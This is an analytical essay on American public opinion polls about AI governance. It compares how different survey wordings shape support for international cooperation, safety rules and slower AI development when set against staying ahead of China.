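In a survey for Fathom, a nonprofit that works on AI governance, 47 percent of respondents supported international cooperation, but only 34 percent did when it would require the United States to cede control, according to Axios' *Americans want AI guardrails but resist key trade-offs, survey finds* (2026). The firm Forbes Tate Partners surveyed 2,036 people online from January 29 to February 4, 2026.

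The cooperation was meant to slow the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most mental work at least as well as people. Fathom's *AI Governance* reports that 83 percent of respondents supported such a slowdown until the risks are better understood, when the question mentioned no trade-off. At least 36 percent therefore supported slowing AGI but not international coordination to manage it. Some of them may want the United States to slow down under its own laws. Others may have supported a slowdown only because they were given no reason to oppose it.

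Fathom also asked people to choose between international coordination on AGI and the United States keeping full control of its AI development. Forty-nine percent chose coordination and 41 percent chose full control. At least 15 percent of respondents must have chosen coordination on this question but not supported it on another that explicitly mentioned the loss of control. These answers are hard to reconcile, since giving up full control means giving up some control. Many people probably had no settled view and reacted to whichever consideration the question emphasized.

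Americans seem more willing to accept binding international rules when they dislike what the rules would forbid. *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (University of Maryland Program for Public Consultation, 2025) reports on a survey of 1,202 adults from opt-in panels in July and August 2025. Respondents read a briefing on lethal autonomous weapons, which use AI to fire on targets without human control, and then arguments for and against a ban. Experts on each side had reviewed the text. Seventy-four percent, down from 81 percent in 2024, wanted the United States to work toward a treaty banning the development of these weapons, with an international agency to enforce it.

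Between 74 and 81 percent of these respondents found the arguments for a treaty convincing. Between 60 and 64 percent found the arguments against it convincing, including the argument that American restraint could give the upper hand to enemies that use such weapons. Many people therefore saw merit in both sides and still supported the treaty.

Support for the weapons treaty was more than twice the 34 percent in Fathom's survey, even though an enforcement agency would take some decisions away from the United States. Respondents in the Maryland survey had a specific danger to weigh against the loss of American control, and the proposal would leave most AI development untouched. The high figure is therefore weak evidence of support for a treaty that limits how powerful AI systems can become. It does suggest that most respondents don't object to an international enforcer in itself.

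### Whom Americans would trust with oversight

Support for an agreement may depend on who would run it. *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) used RAND's spring 2025 survey of 2,000 adults to study whom Americans would trust with advanced AI. Respondents rated how important it was for a responsible entity to monitor and oversee AI systems that rival or exceed human capabilities. Forty-eight percent gave the highest rating, 10, and 78 percent gave at least a 6. The question mentioned the US government and nonprofits as possible overseers, so these ratings do not show demand for international oversight in particular.

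The survey then asked whom people would trust most to "manage and operate" increasingly capable AI systems. They could choose the US government, a foreign government, a multinational partnership, a public-private partnership or private firms. They could also answer that no oversight was necessary, or "none of the above". The options appeared in random order.

"None of the above" was the most common single answer. More than half of the people who chose a form of governance picked either a multinational or a public-private partnership. Sargent and colleagues conclude that many Americans trust international and multiparty bodies to oversee AI, even though most also want the United States to lead.

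This reading overstates the evidence for international oversight. A public-private partnership can be entirely American, so the combined majority does not measure support for involving other countries. The majority also excludes everyone who answered "none of the above". The three researchers treat that answer as having no opinion, but on a question about trust it could equally mean the person trusts none of the options. Operating AI systems is also different from regulating them, so a respondent might like the idea of a multinational laboratory but object to foreign inspectors in American companies.

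Respondents had also rated from 0 to 10 how concerned they would be if China led the world in AI. A multinomial logit model estimated how the odds of choosing each answer over "none of the above" changed with this rating, holding constant age, sex, income, and ratings of the importance of monitoring and of American leadership. For each additional point of concern, the odds of choosing the US government were about 14 percent higher, and the odds of choosing private firms were about 11 percent higher. The odds of choosing a multinational partnership were about 4 percent lower, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

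These effects add up over the scale. The coefficients for the US government and a multinational partnership are 0.135 and −0.046. For two otherwise similar people, one rating their concern about China at 10 and the other at 5, the model implies that the odds of choosing the US government rather than a multinational partnership differ by a factor of

exp(5 × (0.135 + 0.046)) ≈ 2.5.

Each additional point in how important respondents rated monitoring was associated with 23 percent higher odds of choosing a multinational partnership over "none of the above," compared with 12 percent for the US government. People who most want oversight thus lean toward international bodies, unlike those who most fear Chinese leadership, who lean toward American ones. These correlations do not show that hearing about China would change anyone's preference. But Sargent and colleagues suggest that the broader rivalry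 with China may have to ease before Americans accept governance by institutions outside the United States.

Few people choose an international body when they can name only one regulator. Smeltz and El Baz's *Americans Favor Greater AI and Quantum Regulation* reports a June 2025 survey of 1,022 adults by the Chicago Council on Global Affairs, a foreign-policy research organization, and the polling company Ipsos. When asked who should be most responsible for regulating AI and quantum computing, 5 percent chose international organizations, 26 percent chose a consortium of specialist researchers and academics, and 21 percent chose the federal government.

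The 5 percent figure understates support for international cooperation, because people who want the federal government in charge may still want it to coordinate with other countries. Support also seems to depend on how the international body is described. In a Future of Life Institute (2025) survey, international scientific organizations were among the top three choices to determine how companies develop expert-level and superhuman AI. The scientists may have appealed to respondents more than the international membership did. Fathom likewise found that 71 percent trusted independent experts to lead on AI, compared with 51 percent for federal agencies and 37 percent for elected officials.

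In March 2025, Pew Research Center asked 3,605 American adults from its probability panel about specific governments. *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports their answers, with a margin of error of 1.9 points.

| Whom Americans trust to regulate AI use effectively | Trust | Do not trust | Lead of trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 44% | 47% | −3 |
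| European Union | 43% | 40% | +3 |
| China | 13% | 76% | −63 |

Americans trusted the European Union to regulate AI about as much as they trusted their own country. This fits the AI Policy Institute's finding of majority support for shared standards, and it suggests that most people don't object to a regulator just because it is foreign. Far fewer Americans trusted China, about half the median of 27 percent across the 25 countries Pew surveyed. Pew also found that people with an unfavorable view of China were less likely to trust it on AI, so the answers probably reflect attitudes toward the country more than knowledge of its AI laws.

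### Why support for cooperation says little about an agreement with China

Most Americans are open to working with friendly countries on AI. But people can favor this because it would help the United States compete with China, for example by pooling research and chip production with Japan and the Netherlands. Gallup's 61 percent may therefore include many people who would reject any agreement that limits American AI in return for limits on China's.

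Opposition to working with other countries is also ambiguous, as opposition to a pause was. A voter who opposed the AI Policy Institute's shared standards because China would continue without restrictions might still support an agreement that bound China. The 55 percent support for those standards is better evidence about whether voters favor restraint without China, since respondents had just read that China might not take part. The Fox News result is harder to interpret, because the answers do not show whether voters were thinking of Europe, China or foreign influence in general.

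Pew found that Americans have little confidence in China's regulation of AI, but its figures don't show how many would reject an agreement. Someone who doubts that China regulates AI well could want a treaty with inspections for that reason, whether or not they expect China to obey it.

The Committee of 100, an organization of prominent Chinese Americans, asked about China by name in a June 2025 survey. Most Americans favored greater cooperation between the United States and China on diplomatic issues and policies that affect both countries, according to The Star's *US-China cooperation backed by most Americans, new national survey reveals* (2026). But the question was about diplomacy in general. Under an agreement to limit AI, the United States would give up some freedom to develop a technology that most Americans want it to lead in.

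## Choosing between safety and staying ahead of China

Pollsters have mostly tested the argument about China by asking respondents to choose between safety and speed. Between 2024 and 2026, more respondents chose safety on nearly all of these questions, by ratios ranging from about two to one up to nine to one. The exception was a 2024 Public First survey in which choosing safety meant accepting that China might take the lead. In that survey, 35 percent chose safety and 43 percent preferred to stay at the technological frontier.

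### Safety rules or faster development

In a 2025 survey question that named no rival country, Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project asked adults to choose between two policies. The government could maintain rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI capabilities develop more slowly, or develop those capabilities as quickly as possible, even if that means fewer safety rules. Eighty percent chose the rules, 9 percent chose speed and 11 percent were unsure, according to Vigers and Lall.

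The survey has several strengths. Gallup used its own probability panel, which it recruits by calling random phone numbers and sampling home addresses, according to its press release on an earlier survey. Each answer included a drawback, either slower progress or weaker rules. The Special Competitive Studies Project, which wants the United States to outcompete China in technology, also had no obvious interest in finding that Americans would accept slower progress. Campaigners for regulation have since adopted the figure. *AI Polling Memo* (2026), from the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen, cites it as evidence and dates the survey to September 2025, though that may be the month of publication.

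Choosing the rules did not require respondents to accept much, however. "Maintaining" rules sounds like keeping what already exists, and Gallup did not ask which rules people had in mind. The question combined AI safety with data security, so someone who cares mainly about the privacy of medical records would also have chosen the rules. In the same survey, 97 percent agreed that AI safety and security should be subject to rules of some kind, so a policy of reducing them was unlikely to do well.

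Distrust of AI explains only part of the result. Thirty-one percent of respondents trusted AI at least somewhat to make fair and unbiased decisions. The share was 30 percent among those who chose the rules and 56 percent among those who chose speed. About 24 percent of all respondents therefore trusted AI and still wanted to maintain the rules, or roughly three-quarters of everyone who trusted it.

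Only 12 percent of respondents thought the United States was moving ahead of other countries in AI, while 22 percent thought it was falling behind. So at least 68 percent must have accepted slower development without believing that the country was moving ahead. But Gallup did not ask whether they would accept falling behind as a result, and some may have expected other countries to slow down too.

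Opinion on this choice seems to have changed little since Gallup's survey. *Trump and AI* (2026), the toplines of an online poll of 1,007 likely voters on September 15 and 16, 2026, reports that 76 percent prioritized safety in AI, 12 percent prioritized innovation and 11 percent were not sure. Among those who chose, 86 percent picked safety, compared with 90 percent in Gallup's survey. The two results are only roughly comparable, because the newer poll offered single-word options with no mention of downsides and had just asked about President Trump's handling of AI policy. *SCSP American Priorities for AI* (2026), which covers Gallup's follow-up survey of 3,152 adults in June 2026, reports that trust in AI remained low and that people had become less optimistic about its effects on the economy and jobs, which gives no reason to expect a shift toward speed.

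Change Research found a smaller majority when it asked about stricter rules and mentioned competitiveness. It surveyed 2,299 registered voters from March 23 to 28, 2025. *How Voters View AI Safety and Innovation* reports that 62 percent wanted "strict rules to make AI safe and fair", even if they slowed innovation. Twenty percent preferred fewer rules to promote innovation and competitiveness, even if that increased the risks of AI. The remaining 18 percent chose neither.

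Support for the rules was 18 points lower than in Gallup's survey. One reason may be that the question mentioned competitiveness, which gave voters a national interest to weigh against safety. But it also asked about "strict" rules, and some people who would keep today's rules may not want tougher ones. The wording makes it impossible to separate the two explanations.

Swartz later described the March 2025 result as majority support for stricter rules at home even if they made American companies less competitive globally. But the wording Change Research published gave slower innovation as the downside of strict rules, and mentioned competitiveness only as a benefit of having fewer rules. Unless Swartz meant a different question from the same survey, the summary overstates the trade-off voters were asked to accept.

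### When the alternative is a lead over other countries

In late June 2024, the AI Policy Institute asked 1,040 Americans whether they preferred "taking a careful controlled approach" to AI or moving as fast as possible to be the first country with extremely powerful AI. TIME, which had exclusive access to the results, reported that 75 percent of Democrats and the same share of Republicans preferred the careful approach. The poll had a margin of error of 3.4 points.

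The institute described the careful approach as preventing the release of tools that terrorists and foreign adversaries could use against the United States. A voter worried about China therefore had a reason to choose it. Because respondents were choosing between two kinds of national security, their answers are weak evidence of whether people would give up a lead for safety.

Voters were more divided on a question in the same poll that mentioned China. Fifty percent wanted the United States to use its advantage in AI to prevent any country from building a powerful AI system, by enforcing safety restrictions and demanding tests. Twenty-three percent wanted the United States to build powerful AI as fast as possible, to outpace China and gain a decisive advantage. The other 27 percent chose neither.

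Naming China may have made the cautious option less popular, but that option was also far more ambitious than keeping dangerous tools off the market, which a government can do by itself. To stop every country from building powerful AI, the United States would have to force China to comply, and many respondents may have doubted that it could. Supporters also would not have had to give up the American lead, since the policy depends on having one.

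Fox News got the most lopsided result of any pollster that named China. Its two polling firms interviewed 1,001 registered voters from December 12 to 15, 2025. They asked what the top priority for American policy on AI development should be, and varied the order of the two answers. Eighty percent chose careful development to address potential risks and effects within the United States, 19 percent chose rapid advancement to maintain a global lead over China and other nations, and 1 percent did not know (Fox News, 2025).

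Balara (2025), in *Voters say go slow on AI development*, presented this as support for a slower pace. But the interviewers did not use the word "slow" or say that careful development would make the United States lose its lead. A voter could choose careful development while assuming that American companies would stay ahead.

Other answers in the poll suggest that choosing "careful development" committed voters to little. Thirty-seven percent were not very or not at all concerned about AI. Only 20 percent did not choose careful development, so at least 17 percent must have chosen it despite having little or no concern. When Fox News asked whom voters trusted most to regulate AI, 28 percent named the tech industry and 11 percent said there should be no regulation. At least 19 percent of voters therefore chose careful development but either trusted the industry most or wanted no regulation.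 Their choice probably reflected a preference about how companies behave and had little to do with new laws.

In its June 2026 poll, the AI Policy Institute asked voters two similar questions in a row. In one, it told them that some leaders wanted the government to help American companies innovate quickly and "stay ahead of foreign competitors", while some officials feared that advanced models could create national security risks. It then asked whether the government should focus more on AI opportunity or on safety review. Safety review was chosen by 69 percent and opportunity by 19 percent.

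The next question did not mention foreign competitors. The institute told voters that too much regulation could create red tape and slow American innovation, and that some officials wanted a review process like the one for new drugs. Sixty-eight percent chose safety review and 20 percent chose light-touch oversight. Mentioning competitors therefore seems to have made no difference.

This evidence is weaker than it looks. People who had just chosen safety review may have chosen it again to be consistent. The institute also mentioned foreign competitors only in the introduction and did not name China, so respondents did not have to accept falling behind. A passing mention of competition may not change people's opinions, even if the explicit prospect of falling behind would.

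Change Research came closer to asking about an explicit loss in its survey of 2,702 registered voters from April 3 to 7, 2026. Swartz reports that a majority preferred stricter rules for AI even if that meant potentially ceding the American lead to China. Among the polls in which respondents favored safety, this one most directly tests the argument officials make against regulation, because voters had to consider losing the lead, not just slower progress.

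### The survey in which the frontier won

Public First's question had the wording least favorable to safety. It asked whether the United States should stay at the technological frontier by building AI quickly, so that no other country has more powerful systems, or develop AI responsibly, even if this meant slowing down and letting other countries like China take the lead. In *What does the public think about AI?*, Dupont, Ali and colleagues (2024) report that 43 percent chose the frontier, 35 percent chose responsible development, and 22 percent did not know.

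The report came out in May 2024, so the survey is older than most of the others. AI was also less familiar then. Only 13 percent of Americans said they regularly used chatbots such as ChatGPT, whereas 35 percent of voters told Fox News in December 2025 that they used AI at least weekly.

Public First asked respondents to explain their choice in a sentence or two. Those who favored staying at the frontier mostly cited the danger of letting China or another rival get ahead. One wrote, "Don't want China ahead in anything." Several saw American leadership as a form of safety because they worried that an irresponsible country might misuse advanced technology. Bessent made much the same argument in 2026.

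Supporters of responsible development had more varied reasons. Some objected to rushing just to beat someone else, some mentioned deepfakes or racial bias, and some thought that careful work would produce a better product. A Republican man aged 55 to 64 weighed the two dangers directly, saying that China was a threat but that "we can deal with China better than the threat of AI amok".

Public First also presented arguments for both sides, and people agreed with all of them to nearly the same extent. Many respondents evidently found both positions reasonable, and the choice may have been close for a large share of the sample. If so, small changes in wording could change many people's answers.

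Public First returned to the subject the following year in *What does the public think about AI?* (2025), produced for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank that promotes innovation. The report describes Americans as torn over both whether slowing AI development was possible and whether it would be worth doing if it let China take the lead, so the 2024 result was probably not a fluke.

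Doubts about whether AI can be slowed make both surveys harder to interpret. Someone who thinks that nobody can slow AI has little reason to vote for slowing it, even if it seems dangerous, and might choose the frontier option out of resignation. In the 2025 survey, just over a quarter of Americans believed that China had already taken the lead. For them, "letting China take the lead" would describe the present rather than a consequence of safety rules.

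Daniel Castro, who directs ITIF's Center for Data Innovation, wrote in a foreword to the 2024 report that the United States must stay on the frontier of AI development to remain a global leader. Public First's wording suits that position, just as the AI Policy Institute's wording in June 2024 suited a group that campaigns for caution.

### How the wordings differ

The table lists the questions, starting with those that mention no other country. The last column excludes people who chose neither option.

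| Poll | Safety option | Stated cost of safety | Alternative | Safety | Alternative | Neither or not sure | Safety, among those who chose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, 2025 | Maintain rules for AI safety and data security | Slower development | Develop AI as quickly as possible, even with fewer safety rules | 80% | 9% | 11% | 90% |
| Change Research, March 2025 | Strict rules to make AI safe and fair | Slower innovation | Fewer rules, for innovation and competitiveness, even with more risk | 62% | 20% | 18% | 76% |
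| AI Policy Institute, June 2024 | Careful approach that keeps dangerous tools from terrorists and adversaries | None | Move as fast as possible to be the first country with extremely powerful AI | 75% in each party | not reported | not reported | not reported |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Government safety review before release | None | No new review requirements, to help American companies develop AI quickly | 69% | 19% | 12% | 78% |
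| AI Policy Institute, June 2024 | Use the American advantage to stop any country from building powerful AI | None | Build powerful AI as fast as possible to outpace China | 50% | 23% | 27% | 68% |
| Fox News, December 2025 | Careful development to address risks within the United States | None | Rapid advancement to keep a lead over China and others | 80% | 19% | 1% | 81% |
| Change Research, April 2026 | Stricter rules | Possible loss of the lead to China | No stricter rules | a majority | not reported | not reported | not reported |
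| Public First, May 2024 | Develop AI responsibly | Slowing down and letting countries like China take the lead | Stay at the frontier and have the most powerful systems | 35% | 43% | 22% | 45% |

Fox News named China and still found 80 percent for careful development, so naming China is not enough to make safety lose. The drawbacks stated for each option seem to matter more. Gallup stated a drawback for both options, as did Change Research in 2025, while Fox News stated none for either. Public First stated one for safety but none for the frontier option, which offered the world's most powerful systems. Had the company added "even if this means releasing systems that nobody has tested", the frontier option would probably have attracted fewer than 43 percent.

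The polls also differ in what respondents would have to give up. A country can slow down and still lead if its rivals are far enough behind, so people who accept slower development have not agreed to fall behind China. Gallup's respondents could choose the rules and still hope that the United States would keep its lead. Public First ruled out that outcome by mentioning the loss of the lead, and Change Research partly did so in 2026.

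It is harder to compare how certain each question makes the loss of the lead sound. Change Research spoke of "potentially" ceding the lead, which leaves respondents to estimate the risk themselves. A voter might accept strict rules as long as the chance of China overtaking as a result stayed below one in three. If she puts the chance at one in ten, she will choose the rules when a pollster calls the loss possible and reject them when a pollster calls it certain, even though her opinion hasn't changed. Public First's wording lies somewhere in between, because "even if this means" is also conditional, but "letting" suggests that the United States would knowingly stand aside.

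Wording can also make an option more or less appealing, regardless of its drawbacks. Few people want careless AI development, so the word "careful" favors the safety option. But "responsibly" is just as flattering, and only 35 percent chose the option that used it in Public First's poll. Attractive wording therefore cannot fully explain the large majorities in other polls.

Support also depends on how appealing the alternative is. In a June 2026 AI Policy Institute poll, 78 percent supported mandatory standards when the alternative was no regulation, while 62 percent supported government-led standards when the alternative was letting companies set and follow their own. The wording of the government's role differed somewhat between the questions, but the 16-point difference fits the pattern for bans, which also lost support when respondents had a more appealing alternative.

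Voters favor national advantage by a large margin when the alternative is less popular than safety. In the same poll, 71 percent put keeping powerful AI from America's enemies and maintaining the country's strategic advantage first, and 17 percent put the freedom of AI developers first. At least 40 percent of voters chose strategic advantage in this question and safety review in the question about foreign competitors. A sponsor could cite either result as evidence of what voters "prioritize".

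Letting people say they are unsure changes the percentages but cannot explain the whole gap between the Fox News and Public First results. Fox News recorded "don't know" for only 1 percent of respondents, while Public First recorded it for 22 percent. If all of Public First's undecided respondents had chosen responsible development, its share would have risen to 57 percent, still 23 points below the Fox News figure. If they had divided evenly, the frontier option would have led by 54 to 46 percent.

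A change in opinion over time is a more plausible reason and may have contributed to the gap, though wording probably contributed more. The Public First report and the Fox News poll were 19 months apart, and Americans probably became more uneasy about AI in that period. But the AI Policy Institute found its three-quarters majorities for a careful approach within weeks of the Public First report, and Public First still found people torn in 2025.

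The polls also differed in whom they surveyed and how. Gallup and Public First surveyed adults, while Change Research and Fox News surveyed registered voters. About three-quarters of the Fox News respondents spoke to a live interviewer, and some people may be reluctant to tell another person that they would rather be fast than careful. Fox News also asked about income inequality and regulation just before the trade-off question, which may have turned voters' attention to problems at home.

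Because there are so many differences at once, the table can rule out some explanations but cannot measure the effect of any single difference. Measuring that would take a randomized experiment, such as one that changed only "might lose the lead" to "would lose the lead".

The Fox News and Public First figures can still help estimate how many people are open to persuasion. Nineteen percent of voters chose speed even though Fox News mentioned no downside to being careful. Thirty-five percent of adults chose responsible development even though Public First told them China might take the lead. If both groups' views are stable, the remaining 46 percent might favor caution until it threatens the American lead, or might have no settled view. This estimate is rough because the polls had different samples and took place at different times, but it suggests that enough people's answers depend on the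 wording to decide the result.

### Do voters put safety above beating China?

Sponsors and journalists often summarize these results by claiming that voters care more about safety than about beating China. Swartz used a version of this claim as a title. In *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds*, Jones (2026) reported for the news site Semafor on a poll commissioned by the Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of actors, musicians, writers and others whose work AI threatens.

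Jones compared support for guardrails and copyright protection with the share of people who thought it important for America to lead China in technology. If respondents judged these separately, the comparison cannot show which they would give up. Suppose 80 of 100 people want guardrails and 70 want America to lead China. At least 50 must want both. If exactly 50 do, and all of them care more about leading China, then 70 people would choose the lead and 30 would choose guardrails if they had to pick one, even though more people wanted guardrails.

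The AP-NORC poll also had people rate each goal separately, but it found a wider gap. According to Ortutay and Sanders, about 8 in 10 adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly under half said the same about competing with China. If people had to choose, more could still pick competition, but only if most of those who rated both goals highly put China first. No trade-off question suggests that they would do so when the question mentions no downside to safety. The ratings are also useful because NORC did not have to describe a trade-off, so nobody can object that it worded one to favor a side.

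TechNet's *National Tracking Poll* (2025), from an association of technology companies, surveyed 1,978 registered voters from November 22 to 24, 2025, and found that 69 percent would be concerned if adversaries like China were winning the AI race. Three weeks later, a Fox News poll of registered voters found that 80 percent favored developing AI carefully. The two findings sound opposed only because each sponsor asked about one side. If both figures are accurate, at least 49 percent of registered voters would worry about China winning and still prefer careful development.

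Change Research found the same combination in a single March 2025 survey. Sixty-five percent of voters considered preserving the American lead over China a worthwhile goal and 62 percent wanted strict rules, so at least 27 percent held both views.

Critics can fairly object that the wording of some of these polls favors safety. The objection is strongest for the Fox News question and the AI Policy Institute's question about a careful approach, which both made caution sound sensible and free of drawbacks. It also applies to the headlines about them, because a voter who wants AI companies to be careful has not agreed to let China win. The AI Policy Institute's own director, Colson, drew a more modest conclusion in 2024. He told TIME that people saw neither stopping AI development nor giving industry free rein as acceptable, and wanted a "third way" with guardrails.

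The objection is less convincing against the April 2026 Change Research poll, in which voters still chose stricter rules after reading that the country might lose its lead. Wording can also favor staying ahead, as it did in the Public First survey. The question mentioned no downside to having the world's most powerful systems, yet only 43 percent of respondents wanted to stay at the frontier. This result is hard to reconcile with the idea that Americans would put beating China first if pollsters asked them properly.

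Neither side's question wording can be dismissed as a trick, because politicians choose their words too. An official who opposes a safety bill will say that it hands the lead to China, as Public First's question did. Its sponsors will talk about careful development, as Fox News's question did. The description most voters hear may matter as much as the opinions they already hold. America's New Majority Project asked people again after they had considered China's possible dominance, and reports that 50 percent still preferred limits on AI development.

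The headlines overstate what the polls show. Most Americans prefer safety to speed when they can hope to keep the lead over China, and in 2026 a majority of voters accepted some risk to that lead. There is no comparable evidence that a majority would accept China taking the lead in exchange for safety.

### American rules, not agreements with China

Almost all of these questions are about what the United States should do at home. Respondents chose between maintaining and reducing American rules, or between careful and rapid American development. No pollster in the table let respondents choose to slow down if China did the same. The trade-off exists only because the pollsters assumed that China would remain free to continue.

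The results therefore concern unilateral restraint, mostly in mild forms. A voter who accepts some risk to the American lead for the sake of testing might not accept the much larger risk of a pause, so Gallup's 80 percent cannot be counted as evidence of support for a pause, let alone a treaty.

The AI Policy Institute's 2024 question about preventing any country from building powerful AI is a partial exception, because the policy would restrain China as well as the United States. But the institute described the United States using its own advantage to enforce the limits, whereas an agreement would need China's consent. The 50 percent who chose this policy may have included people who would rather dominate China than negotiate with it.

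Opposition in these polls is likewise weak evidence of how people view a treaty. In the same 2024 survey, Public First asked about an intergovernmental organization to monitor AI safety and security, and Dupont and colleagues report that 59 percent wanted one immediately. Only 35 percent had chosen responsible development at the risk of China taking the lead, so at least 24 percent of Americans wanted an international monitor but had not chosen that option. Monitoring AI development is a much weaker measure than limiting it, and Public First did not say whether China would belong to the organization. Still, these people were open to international oversight even though they rejected restraint by the United States alone or were undecided about it.

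One supporter of the frontier, a Republican man between 55 and 64, explained his choice by writing that "Other countries will have no limits" and would pass the United States if it adopted limits. His objection would be much weaker if China accepted the same limits and he believed it would keep to them.

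## Polls that give respondents the China argument and then ask

A trade-off question gets one answer per person, so it cannot show whether the argument about China changes anyone's mind. In 2024 America's New Majority Project, Newt Gingrich's polling group, asked voters the same question before and after raising the prospect that China could lead in AI. Support for limits on AI development fell from 66 to 50 percent. Support for developing AI as fast as possible rose from 19 to 33 percent but remained below support for limits.

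The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation gives people arguments from both sides before asking them to decide. In 2025, 60 percent of its respondents found convincing an argument that included the advantage rivals could gain, yet 74 percent favored a treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons.

### Asking the same question twice

America's New Majority Project's *Rapid Development of AI Technology & the Chinese Threat* (2024) gives the poll's wording and full results. The polling firm McLaughlin & Associates and Gingrich's company Gingrich360 surveyed 2,000 registered voters online from May 11 to 14, 2024. They first asked whether voters preferred policies that allow Americans to develop AI "as quickly as possible" or policies that "put limits on its development".

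The pollsters then told voters that a slowdown in American AI development "could lead to China and the Chinese Communist Party becoming the world leader". They asked whether this or rapid AI development in the United States was the greater risk to the safety of the American people. Forty-three percent chose China becoming the world leader, 36 percent chose rapid development, and 22 percent did not know. The pollsters also asked how much voters trusted the Chinese Communist Party to comply with agreements limiting AI, and 74 percent had no trust. Finally, they repeated the opening question, adding only the word "Now" at the start.

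| Voters | Limits, first answer | Limits, second answer | Fastest development, first answer | Fastest development, second answer | Lead of limits, first answer | Lead of limits, second answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 66% | 50% | 19% | 33% | +47 | +17 |
| Gen Z | 55% | 53% | 34% | 35% | +21 | +18 |
| Millennials | 60% | 50% | 25% | 33% | +35 | +17 |
| Gen X | 65% | 46% | 16% | 36% | +49 | +10 |
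| Baby boomers and older | 73% | 52% | 14% | 30% | +59 | +22 |

Support for limits fell 16 points and support for the fastest development rose 14, cutting the lead for limits by 30 points. Among voters who chose a side, the share favoring limits fell from 78 to 60 percent.

Support for rapid development rose by a net 14 points between the two questions. The project describes this as 14 percent of Americans changing their opinion in favor of rapid development, but if any voters moved the other way, more than 14 percent must have moved toward it. At least 16 percent of all voters switched away from limits, about a quarter of those who had first chosen them.

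Forty-three percent of voters considered Chinese leadership the greater risk, but only 33 percent then wanted the fastest possible development, so at least 10 percent held the first view but not the second. One reason may be that "as quickly as possible" is an extreme position, and a voter can worry about China and still want companies to test their models.

Older voters accounted for most of the change. Gen Z barely changed its answers, and only 23 percent of them considered Chinese leadership the greater risk, compared with 49 percent of baby boomers and older voters. People under 30 made up 15 percent of the sample, or about 300 voters, which is enough to detect a drop as large as the oldest group's 21 points. Younger voters may be less afraid of China. Careless answers could also produce this result, because people who click at random give about the same mix of answers each time.

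### What else could have moved the answers

The project had no comparison group of voters who answered the question twice without hearing about China in between, so there is no measure of how much answers shift just because a question is repeated. The word "Now" may have suggested to voters that the pollsters expected a new answer, while a wish to look consistent would have encouraged them to repeat their first. Nobody can tell which pressure was stronger, so the effect of the China argument could be smaller or larger than 16 points.

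Earlier questions, as well as the sentence about Chinese leadership, may have affected voters' answers. If the project presents the questions in the order they were asked, voters had just considered whether the Chinese Communist Party would honor an agreement, which may have led them to picture limits that only Americans would obey. The 43 percent who had just called Chinese leadership the greater risk may also have felt some obligation to choose speed. The poll cannot separate these influences.

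The pollsters also did not give respondents a reply to the warning about China. A supporter of limits might have said that the United States could slow down somewhat and stay ahead, or that China has its own reasons to fear powerful AI. Either reply would probably have won back some voters.

Researchers have argued over a similar problem in surveys on autonomous weapons. The political scientist Michael Horowitz asked some respondents to assume that such weapons would protect American troops and work better than the alternatives, and he concluded that the public was less opposed than earlier polling had suggested. Duck of Minerva's *How Not to Measure the Public Conscience* (2016), a blog post by a researcher whose own survey had found majority opposition, criticizes this approach. Answers that rest on an assumption show what people would want if it were true, which may differ from what they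 want now. America's New Majority Project used a milder form of the approach, telling voters only that slowing down "could" put China ahead, but it gave them no reason to doubt the claim.

The warning still seems to have had more effect than a general objection. In 2023, YouGov found about the same support for a pause with or without a brief case against it. But YouGov compared separate samples, so its respondents had no earlier answer they might feel pressure to revise.

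The project measured the effect of a single mention of the warning about China, within the same interview. In a real campaign, voters would hear the warning many times, often from politicians they trust, but they would also hear replies to it. Its 50 percent figure could therefore be too high or too low as a forecast of opinion after a long public debate.

In its advice on using the data, America's New Majority Project says that the threat from China "can soften support" for restrictions but that rapid development remains a minority position. That is a fair summary, but the remaining 50 percent cannot be counted as support for a pause, because "limits" could mean anything from safety tests to a ban.

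### Hearing both sides before deciding

The Maryland program calls its method a "policymaking simulation" because it aims to put respondents in a policymaker's position. After a briefing, respondents rate how convincing each argument is, then rate the proposal from 0 (not at all acceptable) to 10 (very acceptable), and finally say whether they favor or oppose it (Kull, Fehsenfeld and Lewitus, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2024). The researchers also run a readability test to check that someone with a high school education could follow the text.

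Under the weapons treaty in these surveys, an AI system could still locate a target and aim at it, but only a person could give the order to fire. A United Nations agency would inspect the weapons of member countries, and countries that stayed out would face pressure to adopt the ban. The Program for Public Consultation asked about the treaty in February 2024 and again in the summer of 2025, with the same four arguments in the same order. The table combines results from its *Survey on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) and *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

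| Argument or decision | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| For: weapons without human control are too risky, and a swarm of drones could attack a city | 89% convinced | 81% convinced |
| Against: the weapons would be more accurate and keep soldiers safer, and those who refuse to sign or who cheat would gain an advantage | 54% convinced | 60% convinced |
| Against: existing treaties already prohibit weapons that cannot tell civilians from military targets | 60% convinced | 64% convinced |
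| For: nobody can know how well the weapons work until armies use them, so caution requires a ban | 77% convinced | 74% convinced |
| Final decision | 81% in favor, 19% opposed | 74% in favor, 26% opposed |

The 60 percent figure is a poor measure of support for the argument about rivals, because the program put that argument at the end of a paragraph that made several other points. A respondent who cared only about keeping soldiers safe could have called the whole paragraph convincing. The text also referred to "countries or terrorist groups" without naming China, so respondents may have had Russia or the Islamic State in mind.

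In 2025, at least 34 percent of adults found the paragraph that mentioned rivals convincing and still favored the treaty. They made up more than half of everyone who found it convincing. But people can find an argument convincing without letting it decide their position, and at least 41 percent found both this paragraph and the opening argument for the treaty convincing. The two differed more in how many adults found them very convincing, with 48 percent for the opening argument and 22 percent for the paragraph about rivals.

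Two features of the questionnaire may have increased support for the treaty. A supporter's argument came last, just before the decision. Also, when the Program for Public Consultation restated the proposal, it wrote that the United States "is actively working with other nations" to create the treaty. Some respondents could have read this as a description of current policy, and they may have been more willing to approve the treaty as a result. The program's *Americans on Regulating Artificial Intelligence (AI)* states that more than a hundred countries support a ban but the United States does not.

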